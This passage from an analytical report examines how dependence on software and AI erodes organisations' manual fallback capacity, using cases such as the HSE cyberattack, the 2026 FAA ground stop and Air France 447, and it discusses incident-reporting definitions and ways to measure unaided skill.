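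PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, reports that the attackers released a key to unscramble the files after six days, but does not explain why. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications a month after the attack, and it took 130 days to restore 99% of them. Recovering everything from backup tapes would have taken longer.

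PwC's main findings don't give the share of normal work that the hospitals managed on paper. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled some services, but a hospital that cancelled one clinic counts the same as one that cancelled nearly everything. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, describes the effects on individual services. Five centres stopped radiotherapy, and the HSE arranged urgent treatment in private hospitals. Staff could still take X-rays but could not look up a patient's earlier ones or send images to other hospitals. Blood tests, admissions and discharges took longer.

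The HSE also cancelled many appointments that spring because of Covid-19, and could not say how many patients waited longer because of the attack. The HSE spent €51 million in 2021 on recovery and better security. That figure excludes the independently run hospitals and the time staff spent keeping paper records and later typing them up.

PwC judged that the services still relying on paper were "arguably best-equipped" to keep going. Their staff used the forms every day and had the patients' earlier notes. This is the clearest success in the Irish case, although PwC gives no figures for it. These services had never given up the manual method, so we can't tell from them whether a hospital that uses computers every day could maintain a paper method as well. PwC took their success as evidence that the health service needed modernising, because patients on paper records miss the benefits of digital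 ones for the rest of the year. A digital service could gain part of the same advantage by regularly printing key information and having staff practise working from it.

Recent experience also helped. The HSE's press office had no written crisis plan, but its staff had handled other emergencies and had organised their response by eight o'clock on the first morning. Elsewhere in the HSE, staff had recovery plans but often could not read them without a computer.

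### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a flood of data disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the Federal Aviation Administration's 22 main control centres for aircraft en route. The agency stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the stop as a precaution.

About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all of them landed safely. According to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), controllers still had enough radio frequencies and radar feeds to track aircraft and talk to them. Life-saving, police and military flights also continued. The fallback succeeded partly because the agency had reduced traffic to what the remaining equipment could support. Keeping aircraft on the ground is air traffic control's closest equivalent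 to the plant shutdown that Bainbridge advised, though it was expensive.

No ordinary flights departed during the stop. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. Weissert, Funk and Golden (2026), in *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out*, report more than 2,500 further cancellations on the Saturday. The head of the FAA expected normal service by the end of Sunday, according to Kruesi (2026) in *US air travel should normalize Sunday after ground stop triggers mass cancellations*.

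The safe landings are weak evidence of how well controllers could work without automation, because much of their equipment was still running. If all the radar feeds had failed, they would have faced a much harder test.

According to Kruesi, the technicians' union complained that the FAA normally asks its own technicians to assess the risks of an upgrade beforehand but had not done so this time. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites where the excess data originated. If the union is right, the agency still had people with the relevant knowledge but did not use them. Investigators had not yet established the root cause, so it is unclear whether the technicians would have spotted the problem.

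### Was it skill, staff, equipment or records?

None of these accounts shows that lost skill was the main reason the work stopped. A rough way to separate the causes is to imagine supplying one missing thing at a time and ask how much more work people could have done.

In Britain, the main shortage was of terminals and people trained to use them. Staff at NATS's second control centre, at Prestwick, had terminals but had only learned to make minor edits, not to enter whole flight plans. If they had been trained and had matched Swanwick's output, the two centres together would have managed 120 plans an hour, or 15% of the busy rate, and most flights would still have had to wait. The review does not suggest that the Prestwick staff had ever been able to enter full plans, so they had not necessarily lost that skill.

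In Ireland, the radiotherapy machines were shut down, so staff could not have treated patients with them, however much they had practiced with paper. Even doctors who were good at reading X-rays needed last year's image to compare with a new one. Staff had given some patients temporary record numbers, which someone had to match to the right files after the outage, and the HSE reported that it could not retrieve some data.

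In the Irish case, a loss of skill is most likely to show in the paper notes. The Comptroller and Auditor General thought staff might have failed to record some information because they had no software to prompt them. Staff may have come to depend on the prompts, but people who wrote paper notes before computers also forgot things. Nobody can tell whether staff had become worse at taking notes without a comparison with those years or with the services that still used paper.

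Skill matters even when an outage doesn't expose a lack of it. An outage reveals only the tightest limit on the work, and the next limit stays hidden until that one is removed. If the hypothetical claims office has no paper forms, it will process no claims during an outage, whether its clerks are experts or beginners. Reviewers would then blame the missing forms, and the managers might buy some. They would find out only in the next outage that six of the ten staff don't know how to fill them in.

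Skill may also matter more for repairing a system than for doing its work by hand. NATS's most senior engineers did not recognise the fault message and needed the manufacturer to interpret it. The manufacturer did not think the engineers could reasonably have found the cause alone, because it lay in the connection between two systems. In effect, NATS depended on an outside company for the knowledge to end the outage, as AccComp did for the knowledge to replace its old program.

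### Why a long outage is a different test

Unfinished work piles up throughout an outage, and how long it takes to clear depends on the organisation's spare capacity afterwards. If the claims office can process 1,100 claims a day once its software returns, and 1,000 new ones arrive each day, it can clear only 100 old claims a day. The table compares the office's fallback capacity of 6% with a hypothetical 50%.

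| Length of outage | Backlog with a 6% fallback | Days to clear it | Backlog with a 50% fallback | Days to clear it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 working day | 940 | 9 | 500 | 5 |
| 5 working days | 4,700 | 47 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 20 working days | 18,800 | 188 | 10,000 | 100 |

With the weaker fallback, a month's outage leads to about nine months of late claims. The US ground stop was similar. It lasted less than five hours, but the head of the FAA expected flights to take about two days to return to normal, roughly ten times as long. The comparison is loose because airlines cancel flights rather than queue them.

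The table also assumes that the fallback works equally well throughout an outage, but it may not. In Britain it weakened within hours because the stored data went out of date. NATS told the panel that storing more than four hours of data would not have solved this, since after about two hours there would be too many changes to type in. Over weeks, people get tired and run out of supplies. PwC describes Irish health staff as going "above and beyond", which is hard to keep up for four months. A long outage can also improve a fallback, because people get better with practice and have time to find equipment or outside help. PwC did not measure output over time, so it is unclear which effect was stronger in Ireland.

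An outage can outlast a fallback plan that works. PwC advises organisations to prepare workarounds for a total loss of IT lasting up to several weeks, and the Joint Commission similarly recommended that American hospitals plan for four weeks. About half of the HSE's applications were still down after a month. A hospital with a good four-week plan would have needed either a second plan or to have its systems restored early. The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its staff had to draw one up during the crisis.

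Working on paper also adds to the backlog because somebody has to enter the records afterwards. Staff were still matching temporary records to patients' files when PwC published its review in December 2021, more than ten weeks after the HSE had restored nearly all its applications.

Ireland's experience was probably worse than most. The Comptroller and Auditor General compares its 130 days with an average of 70 days to contain a data breach among 550 organisations that IBM reviewed. Many of those breaches may not have stopped anyone from working, so a typical outage could be much shorter still. Governments commission long reviews of national disasters, while a hospital that copes on paper for an afternoon may never write the experience up. The published cases therefore overstate how badly an average outage goes. Fallbacks may also look better than they are, because getting through hundreds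 of brief outages is little evidence that the same people could manage for a month.

### Outages of AI services

Reports on the outages of November 2026 offer only anecdotes about dependence on AI. A failure at Microsoft on 11 November interrupted the company's AI assistant, Copilot, along with email and the meeting software Teams. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report disruption to businesses worldwide but give no figure for how much work people did without Copilot. They also report a content creator's believable but unquantified claim that the run of failures had made people realise how much of their lives they had handed over to such systems.

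Better records of that day would still not have isolated the effect of losing AI, because people had lost their email too. An hour in which only the AI service failed would be more informative. An employer could compare the output of teams that use it heavily with that of teams that rarely do, and check whether the gap changed during that hour. It would also have to record who switched to another company's AI, since their output would reflect the quality of the substitute rather than how well they worked unaided. People might also put off the tasks they normally give to AI and do other work until it came back, so their output could hold up for an hour even if they could no longer do those tasks themselves.

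Such opportunities may become more common. AI tools are finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations are hurrying to install the fixes, which sometimes cause failures. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the US director of national intelligence blamed this kind of patching for an outage at the National Security Agency on 17 November. More frequent failures would also strengthen the case for funding a fallback. NATS's extra staff would be poor value if they prevented one bad day in twenty years, but much better value if they prevented one every five years.

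## Why incident reports miss the loss

Managers and regulators collect incident reports partly to get early warning of problems, but a manual fallback can disappear without anything going wrong, and then nobody has a reason to write a report. Incident reports have worked well in aviation. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own failures. An organisation that relies on outages to find out what its fallback can do learns this too late to act.

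### How an event becomes a report

Most reporting schemes need an event, enough harm to meet a threshold, someone to report it and a cause to record. Suppose the claims office's software pays someone £50 instead of £500. The claimant complains, the error is large enough to count under the office's rules, and a clerk fills in a form and ticks "software error".

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes how companies, users and victims can supply such reports, which help others prevent repeats, discover new risks, check safeguards and price insurance. Its working definition covers harm and near misses, but as of July 2025 experts had not agreed on what an AI incident is. The wording makes little difference to the £50 payment but matters much more for a gradual loss.

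### One office, several definitions

Suppose the last four clerks who could process claims by hand have left the office. The office now has no fallback if the software fails, but the software is running well and every claimant is paid the right amount on time.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published definitions of AI incidents and hazards that many governments can share. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The office has caused none of these. An AI hazard only has to be something that could plausibly lead to such harm, and it can be a circumstance rather than a particular event. If the claims pay for people's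 medicines, the office's situation probably qualifies as a hazard, because using the software has left it with no other way to pay the claims.

The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term. Article 3, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The office does not qualify, because its software has neither failed nor hurt anyone. The word "irreversible" could also exclude many long outages. Ireland's health service eventually recovered from its cyberattack, so even an AI failure on that scale might count only because it harmed particular patients.

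Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Suppliers may hear quickly when their software fails, but they have little way of knowing whether a customer's staff could still work without it. Under a 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office will receive some of the reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

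The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The remaining provisions that lawmakers did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 73 will probably produce few reports until the high-risk rules also apply.

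The AI Incident Database has the most detailed entry criteria. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to start by identifying a specific event, and add that a "general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough". The claims office has no such event. It does not count as a near harm either, because that requires a chain of events that would have hurt someone without intervention from outside the system. An office whose clerks paid urgent claims by hand during an outage could therefore appear in the database as a near harm, while an office with no such clerks would not appear until somebody got hurt.

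The database also has a looser category, the "issue", for harm that hasn't happened yet or that nobody has detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that built up because the definition of an incident was too "eventy" to include them. The claims office might qualify as an issue, but the database relies on public sources, so somebody would first have to publish something about it.

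| Definition | Software works, but nobody could replace it | Software fails for a week and a patient becomes seriously ill without medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD incident | No | Yes |
| OECD hazard | Probably | Already an incident |
| EU serious incident | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database incident | No | Yes, if a public source documents the harm |
| AI Incident Database issue | Possibly, if someone publishes it | Already an incident |

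Less serious outages might never enter the database, since Atherton and McGregor normally exclude routine downtime.

### Fewer reports, less capacity

Better software reduces the number of incidents, but it can also give staff less practice at manual work. The table shows invented figures for the claims office over nine years, starting just after the staff cuts. About 100 of each day's 1,000 claims are urgent, and staff process those first in an outage.

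| Years after the cuts | Incident reports that year | Staff who can work by hand | Claims each per day | Fallback capacity | Urgent claims missed per day of outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 200 (20%) | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 18 | 144 (14%) | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 96 (10%) | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 60 (6%) | 40 |

The office has become much safer on ordinary days, and claimants now suffer 35 fewer errors a year. A manager who sees only the second column would see this improvement but not the harm an outage could do. A five-day outage in the ninth year would leave 200 urgent claims unpaid. If the office has one such outage every five years, that averages 40 unpaid claims a year, which roughly cancels the improvement if an unpaid urgent claim is as bad as an error.

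### People who cannot tell what is missing

Staff who noticed the loss could report it without waiting for an event. But noticing it takes some of the knowledge they are losing. AccComp's accountants had less contact with the tax agency while their program worked, so they had fewer chances to discover what they no longer understood. The radiotherapy staff Ehsan and colleagues studied did notice changes, but researchers asked them about their skills for a year.

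Newcomers who have never processed a claim by hand find the loss even harder to notice, because they have no earlier performance to compare with. They may well know that they could not do it, but consider that normal for the job. Experienced clerks can make the comparison, but they may reasonably worry about how their managers will respond if they report that they can no longer do part of their job.

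### Five years without a test

An outage would reveal the problem, but it might not come for a long time. Suppose an office needs its fallback once every five years on average, and failures happen at random at a constant rate. The chance of no failures in *t* years is then *e* to the power −*t*/5, which is about 37% for five years.

| Period | Chance of no test, if failures come every 5 years on average | Chance of no test, if they come every 20 years |
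| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 37% | 78% |
| 10 years | 14% | 61% |
| 15 years | 5% | 47% |

Of 100 similar offices that lost their manual skills over five years, about 37 would have had no outage in that time to reveal the loss. More reliable software makes the wait for such an outage longer. If outages come in clusters, as they did in November 2026, an office is also more likely to go five years without one, even at the same average rate.

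A period without outages doesn't show whether the fallback still works. If the failure rate is constant, it also doesn't mean that an outage is overdue. With an average of one outage every five years, an office that has just gone five years without one should still expect to wait another five on average. When an outage does come, it may be too short to reveal much about the fallback.

### What investigators found after Air France flight 447

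Whoever reports a failure has to record a cause, and the obvious candidates are the machine and the person using it. Atherton and McGregor suggest looking at AI incidents in three ways: misuse, failure and security. An outage would come under "failure" whether or not staff could have covered for it ten years earlier.

The crash of Air France flight 447 could have had an equally simple explanation. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board, when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

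The manual task was simple at first. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, includes a simulation of the first minute. If the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in altitude. The instruments showed wrong speeds for about a minute at most.

A one-page report could have correctly listed ice and pilot error as causes. Airbus and Air France already knew about the ice problem from earlier reports and had decided to replace the probes. The first aircraft received new ones two days before the crash. But no one had noticed from those reports that crews were failing to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

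BEA established this by studying 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings, using both the crews' reports and the recorded data. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. But BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure, and four crews had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. In a separate comparison of 17 similar events, BEA found that crews rarely used the procedure and some did not see the point of it.

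Because these flights had ended safely and a written procedure existed, the airline, Airbus and the regulators thought they had the risk under control. In practice, the procedure was little more than a formal alternative. BEA also found that neither copilot on flight 447 had any training in flying by hand at high altitude or in using the procedure there.

Official inspections had not exposed the weakness. French inspectors carried out about 80 a year at Air France, or one for every 4,400 flights, and crews knew what the inspectors wanted to see. An internal Air France review did find that some pilots flew poorly, especially long-haul pilots and those trained from scratch for airline work.

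This is better evidence of missing training than of skill erosion. The Irish Times' *Air France pilots who crashed lacked training, report finds* predicted that the findings would strengthen the case of critics who thought automation had weakened pilots' manual flying, but BEA did not measure whether pilots had once been better. A pilot with more practice might still have crashed, because BEA also attached importance to the crew's shock, the lack of a clear message about the airspeed fault, and a display that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

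People still disagree about who was responsible for the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. A French court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both of manslaughter in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the appeals court thought the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate training. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal and the ruling contradicted both the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

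Courts have disagreed about this even after 17 years, so a clerk who has to tick one box on a form is unlikely to get it right. BEA's investigation took three years, and searchers needed 23 months to recover the flight recorders. Few organisations would pay for even a small fraction of that work after a week of late claims.

### Near misses and slow hazards

The flights that BEA compared are also a good argument for reporting events in which nobody gets hurt. Each looked like a minor fault that the crew had handled, but together they showed that crews were not using the procedure. Voluntary schemes collect such reports. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can confidentially describe a problem in their own words to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They can include details that no tick-box covers, such as a pilot not having flown by hand for months.

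The claims office could invite clerks to report whenever they would have been stuck without the software. A clerk who tried to check a payment by hand and gave up could then report that, even if the payment was correct. If such reports rose from two in one year to ten the next, the office would have reason to look more closely.

Regulators could also directly ask for reports of slow losses. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) is meant to leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. A government could therefore classify an essential service with no usable fallback as a hazard, even if its software has never failed.

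These reports would still depend on what people notice. The four crews who misread their airspeed problem could not have described it accurately, and BEA found that crews' reports do not always show how serious an event was. Investigators often needed recorded data to establish what had happened, but an office that has not processed claims by hand for years has no comparable data.

### What broader reporting would cost

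More reports can make the important ones harder to find. The BEA says French regulators received so many air safety reports, of such varied severity, that they had trouble sorting them.

Slow losses would also be difficult to count consistently. Researchers who classified 100 entries in the AI Incident Database recorded 41 as harm and 15 as near misses, but could not tell for the other 44. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and finds that some kinds are ambiguous however carefully editors treat them. A slow loss also has no obvious date or boundary, so one office might report when its fallback capacity dropped below 50%, and another might wait until it reached 5%. A newspaper article about deskilling could then prompt more reports and raise the total, even if no office had lost any capacity that year. Counting slow losses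 separately, as the database does with issues, would at least keep the incident figures comparable from year to year.

Checking the reports would take many more staff than reading them. If 10,000 departments each filed one report a year, and each report took half an hour to read, about three full-time staff could read them all. To check whether the reports were accurate, inspectors would have to watch people try to work without the system. If two inspectors spent a day at each department, the visits would take 20,000 working days, or about 90 full-time staff. Visiting a random sample of 500 departments would take only about five staff, and inspectors could do that without waiting for anyone to file a report.

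## Indicators that measure the remaining alternatives

Ordinary performance figures are little help to an inspector checking an office's fallback, because they measure the staff and the software together. They can even look normal while part of the work has stopped. Gan and Gan give the example of program code that still compiles after the scanner meant to check it has failed.

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) treats rising output with AI, combined with weakening unaided performance, as a warning sign that fallback capacity is eroding. A manager can read output with AI from a weekly report, but measuring unaided performance takes deliberate effort.

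### What to measure

An office can lose its alternative through skills, through equipment and services, or through institutional habit, so it needs indicators for all three.

| Channel | Indicator | How to collect it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | Claims a person gets right in a day with the software off | A timed test on past claims with known answers | How people cope with angry callers and a growing backlog |
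| Skills | Days since each person last worked unaided | Software logs, or a diary | Whether they did it well |
| Skills | Number and age of people who passed the last test | Test results and staff records | Whether they would be free to help |
| Equipment and services | Spares that work | Switch on a random sample | Faults that appear after hours of use |
| Equipment and services | Counters, telephone lines and other access points | Test calls and visits | How many people they could serve at once |
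| Equipment and services | Suppliers who can deliver in time | A small trial order | Other customers ordering the same week |
| Institutions | Funded posts that include manual work | The budget | Whether managers use the time for something else |
| Institutions | Procedures that still work | Ask a newcomer to follow them step by step | Rare cases |
| Institutions | Legal permission to work without the system | A written answer from the regulator | Later changes to the rules |

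The office has to decide what clerks may use besides the software in the timed test. Trattner points out that a test measures different abilities depending on whether people can use ordinary reference sources. If clerks would have the manual and a calculator in an outage, they should have them in the test.

The office should track the unaided score, not the drop from normal output. Suppose a clerk processes 100 claims a day with the software and 20 without it, a drop of 80. If a better version lets the clerk process 150, the drop grows to 130, even though the clerk still processes 20 without it.

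A test of people who check software's work should include deliberate errors. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* suggests trials that introduce controlled AI errors and record whether users notice, whether human help arrives, and how long it takes to restore acceptable performance.

The number of days since someone last did the task unaided is much easier to collect, because most software already logs who used it. It is only a rough guide to skill. *Sustained success in endoscopic performance* covers 703 doctors in Ireland's national monitoring scheme for colonoscopy and similar examinations. Doctors who averaged at least 100 colonoscopies a year found polyps in 32% of those procedures, compared with 28.9% for the other doctors. But the correlation between volume and detection was 0.135, so volume accounts for about 2% of the variation in detection among doctors.

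The ages of capable staff matter because retirement reduces fallback capacity even when skills don't decline. If the claims office's four capable clerks are 58, 60, 63 and 64, and everyone retires at 65, it will lose half of them within two years.

### The scarcest resource sets the limit

These measurements are easiest to combine in the same unit, such as claims a day. Fallback capacity cannot exceed the lowest of them. Another hypothetical office also receives 1,000 claims a day but has looked after its clerks.

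| What the fallback needs | What the office has | Claims a day this supports | Share of normal volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained clerks | 45, at 20 claims each | 900 | 90% |
| Paper forms | A printer who can deliver 800 a day | 800 | 80% |
| Payment without the software | One telephone line to the bank, at 20 payments a day | 20 | 2% |
| Legal permission | Rules that allow paper claims | 1,000 | 100% |

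The average score is 68%, but the office can complete only 20 claims a day, or 2%. In a five-day outage it would pay 100 claims, while a manager who relied on the average would expect it to pay 3,400. Training five more clerks would raise the average to 70.5% without increasing the number of claims paid. A second telephone line would double the number of claims paid but raise the average by only half a point.

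The lowest figure is an upper limit, and the office may not reach it. If each of the four items has an independent 90% chance of working on the day, the chance that all four work is only 66%. Stocks also run out. An office that relies on 4,000 stored forms and uses 800 a day has none left on the sixth day. But people can sometimes work around a shortage, for instance by writing claims on plain paper, so a very low figure is a reason to investigate before spending money.

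Restoring an alternative takes as long as its slowest step, provided all the steps start at once. If a bank needs two weeks to add telephone lines and six months to train new clerks, an office short of both will need six months.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a proposed framework for firms that depend on AI, argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". It counts a human fallback only if the firm has staffed it, kept its staff competent and practised it often enough. These conditions are sensible, but a firm could meet all three and still have too little capacity, for example if it has only one telephone line to its bank.

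### Detection rates for individual doctors

Colonoscopy probably has the best-developed routine measure of individual performance. The American Gastroenterological Association advises clinics to measure each doctor's adenoma detection rate at least once a year or after 250 screening examinations, and to aim for 30% or more. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a large study in which each one-percentage-point rise in the rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations. If that relationship holds, a six-point fall like the one in the Polish study would mean about 20% more risk.

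The rate describes the fallback only if clinics calculate it separately for examinations without AI. Otherwise, better software could hide a decline in a doctor's skill. Sánchez recommends measuring performance both with and without assistance. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's advice to monitor detection before, during and after AI is introduced. In the society's vote, 92% agreed with this advice, which rests on expert opinion because there were few prospective studies. Mori and colleagues add that clinics might need a "washout period", a stretch without AI, to see what doctors can do alone.

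Separate rates still vary a lot by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from a rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, a clinic needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

examinations in each period. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, that is 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036, or about 820. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years of examinations before the change and another five after it. Many of these veteran doctors would retire first.

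With 250 examinations in each period, the clinic would have only about a 34% chance of detecting the fall. In the Irish scheme, 46% of the doctors averaged fewer than 100 colonoscopies a year, with or without AI, so most doctors there would need more than eight years to do enough examinations for each period.

The Norwegian trial shows how noisy individual records are. One experienced doctor's rate dropped from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% after its removal, a larger fall than the Polish average. But these rates come from only 216 examinations before and 260 after, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 1, so the drop could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why another experienced doctor's rate nearly doubled, from 14.3% to 27.7%.

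Even a sizeable trial can be too small to detect a change reliably. Pedersen and colleagues studied experienced and inexperienced doctors, and planned 688 examinations per phase for each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The sample-size formula gives about twice as many. Their figure is right if the two groups are analysed together, but they reported them separately. They later raised the planned total to 5,000 examinations and put the chance of detecting the rise at 87%. That again fits a combined analysis, and the chance for each group alone would be about 59%.

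### Pooling and standard test cases

A clinic doesn't have to wait a decade if it measures something else.

| Approach | Needed in each period | Time this takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One doctor's unaided examinations | 820 | Almost 5 years |
| 19 doctors pooled | 820 between them | About 3 months |
| 19 doctors pooled, plus an equal group who never use AI | 1,700 in each group | About 6 months |
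| One doctor watching recorded clips | 110 clips that contain an adenoma, mixed with clips that don't | About 2 hours |

Pooling is quick, but it can hide a serious problem in one person. If one of the 19 doctors started finding half as many adenomas and the rest stayed the same, the pooled rate would fall by only 0.75 points. The clinic would need about 57,000 examinations in each period to detect that, or 18 years' work. The doctor's own record would probably show the fall within nine months. Clinics should therefore monitor the pooled rate for small changes and each doctor's rate for large ones.

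Clinics can also count more of each doctor's work. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric*, two American societies now count all colonoscopies in patients aged 45 and over, instead of only screening examinations, with a benchmark of 35%. This makes the samples larger, but it also makes the rate depend more on the mix of patients. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If surveillance patients replaced 15 in every 100 patients, all from the inflammatory bowel disease group, the overall rate would rise by six points with no change in anyone's skill. A comparison group helps with this only if its patients change in the same way.

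Recorded clips avoid this problem because every doctor sees cases of known difficulty. They also require fewer cases, because patients without adenomas reveal little about skill. If 35.5% of patients have an adenoma, a detection rate of 28.4% means that the doctor finds one in 80% of the patients who have any, and a rate of 22.4% means 63%. About 110 clips before and 110 after are enough to detect that difference if every clip used for the calculation contains an adenoma. Clips without adenomas are included to catch doctors who report one every time.

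Trattner's advice to use new cases applies here, since doctors may remember clips they have seen. A clinic could prepare two sets of clips and have half the doctors start with each set. Clips test only whether doctors recognise an adenoma on a screen. A doctor could do well on them and still miss part of the bowel when steering the camera. A physical simulator would test some of the steering, but only as well as it imitates a real bowel.

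The claims office can detect a decline more easily because it can count output instead of waiting for rare findings. If a clerk's daily total typically varies by about four claims, ten days of testing in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 claims a day to 15.

### Watching normal flights

Some airlines send observers on ordinary flights to see how crews work when nothing has gone wrong. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) describes how trained observers, mostly pilots from the same airline, sit in the spare cockpit seat and record problems, errors and how the crew deals with them. The programme is voluntary and the records are confidential. Flight-data monitoring picks out flights that exceeded set limits, and pilots file reports only when there is an event to describe, but observers also see uneventful flights.

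The FAA recommends at least 50 observations for each fleet, repeated every three years to see whether changes have worked. It suggests that if 5% of crews make the same error, the problem may be with those crews, but if 50% do, the procedure itself is probably at fault. After the Air France crash, BEA compared flights and found that crews rarely used the procedure airlines had for failed airspeed readings. Observing 50 ordinary flights might not have exposed this sooner, because observers would be unlikely to see even one such failure.

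Observing 50 flights is enough to detect a common habit. If crews skip a cross-check on 5% of flights, observers have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. A sample this small is less useful for measuring change, because if 10 of the 50 crews skip the cross-check, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

Observers can't tell how well a crew would fly with the automation off, because on a normal flight it is mostly on. They could record how many minutes each pilot flew by hand. An airline that collected these records would know which pilots were out of practice and could send them to a simulator.

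### Banks and their AI suppliers

British financial regulators require banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm to customers or markets. Banks then test whether they could stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. This is close to measuring a fallback, since the bank must name a service and a limit. A test would show whether the bank could resume payments within, say, a day, but not whether staff could make payments themselves, because a bank can pass by switching to a second computer system. Testing the manual method would require a scenario in which the second system also fails.

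Regulators know much less about AI in particular. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data annually, and none did so more often. Many surveys of firms are voluntary, and regulators tend to rely on the firms' own judgment of which AI services are critical.

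The board proposes indicators of how hard an AI supplier would be to replace, including the number of competing suppliers, the cost of switching and the time it would take. It found little evidence that authorities were examining this in depth. The need to do so seems to be growing. In a British survey that the board cites, outside suppliers provided 33% of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, and the three most-named model suppliers accounted for 44% of those named, up from 18%.

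These indicators would detect dependence on a single supplier but would miss a bank that can choose among five AI suppliers and has nobody left who can assess a loan application. None of the board's proposed indicators measures whether staff could do the work without AI. A regulator could cheaply add a question about this to an existing survey, but the answers would be opinions unless some firms also tested whether their staff could do it.

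The board also mentions a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume and price variability. This suggests that some investors rely on ChatGPT, but an investor who waits an hour for it to return may have been able to carry on without it.

### Objections to testing

People may behave differently when someone is watching. The FAA warns that pilots who suspect spying will give an "angel" performance, so it advises airlines to involve the pilots' union and let any pilot refuse an observer. The FAA's *General Questions*, which covers similar programmes for maintenance and ground crews, says that people "work to the rules" in front of an auditor but soon relax with colleagues. One drawback of letting pilots refuse is that the least confident may be the most likely to do so.

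Training for the test is less of a concern if the test resembles the job, because a clerk who practises until she can process a day's claims by hand has regained the skill the office wanted. It is a problem when the test is narrow, for example if it reuses ten familiar claims. The office can draw fresh claims and choose the clerks at random. It should also decide how much warning to give, since a surprise test shows what would happen in a sudden outage, while an announced one is a better guide to a planned withdrawal of the system.

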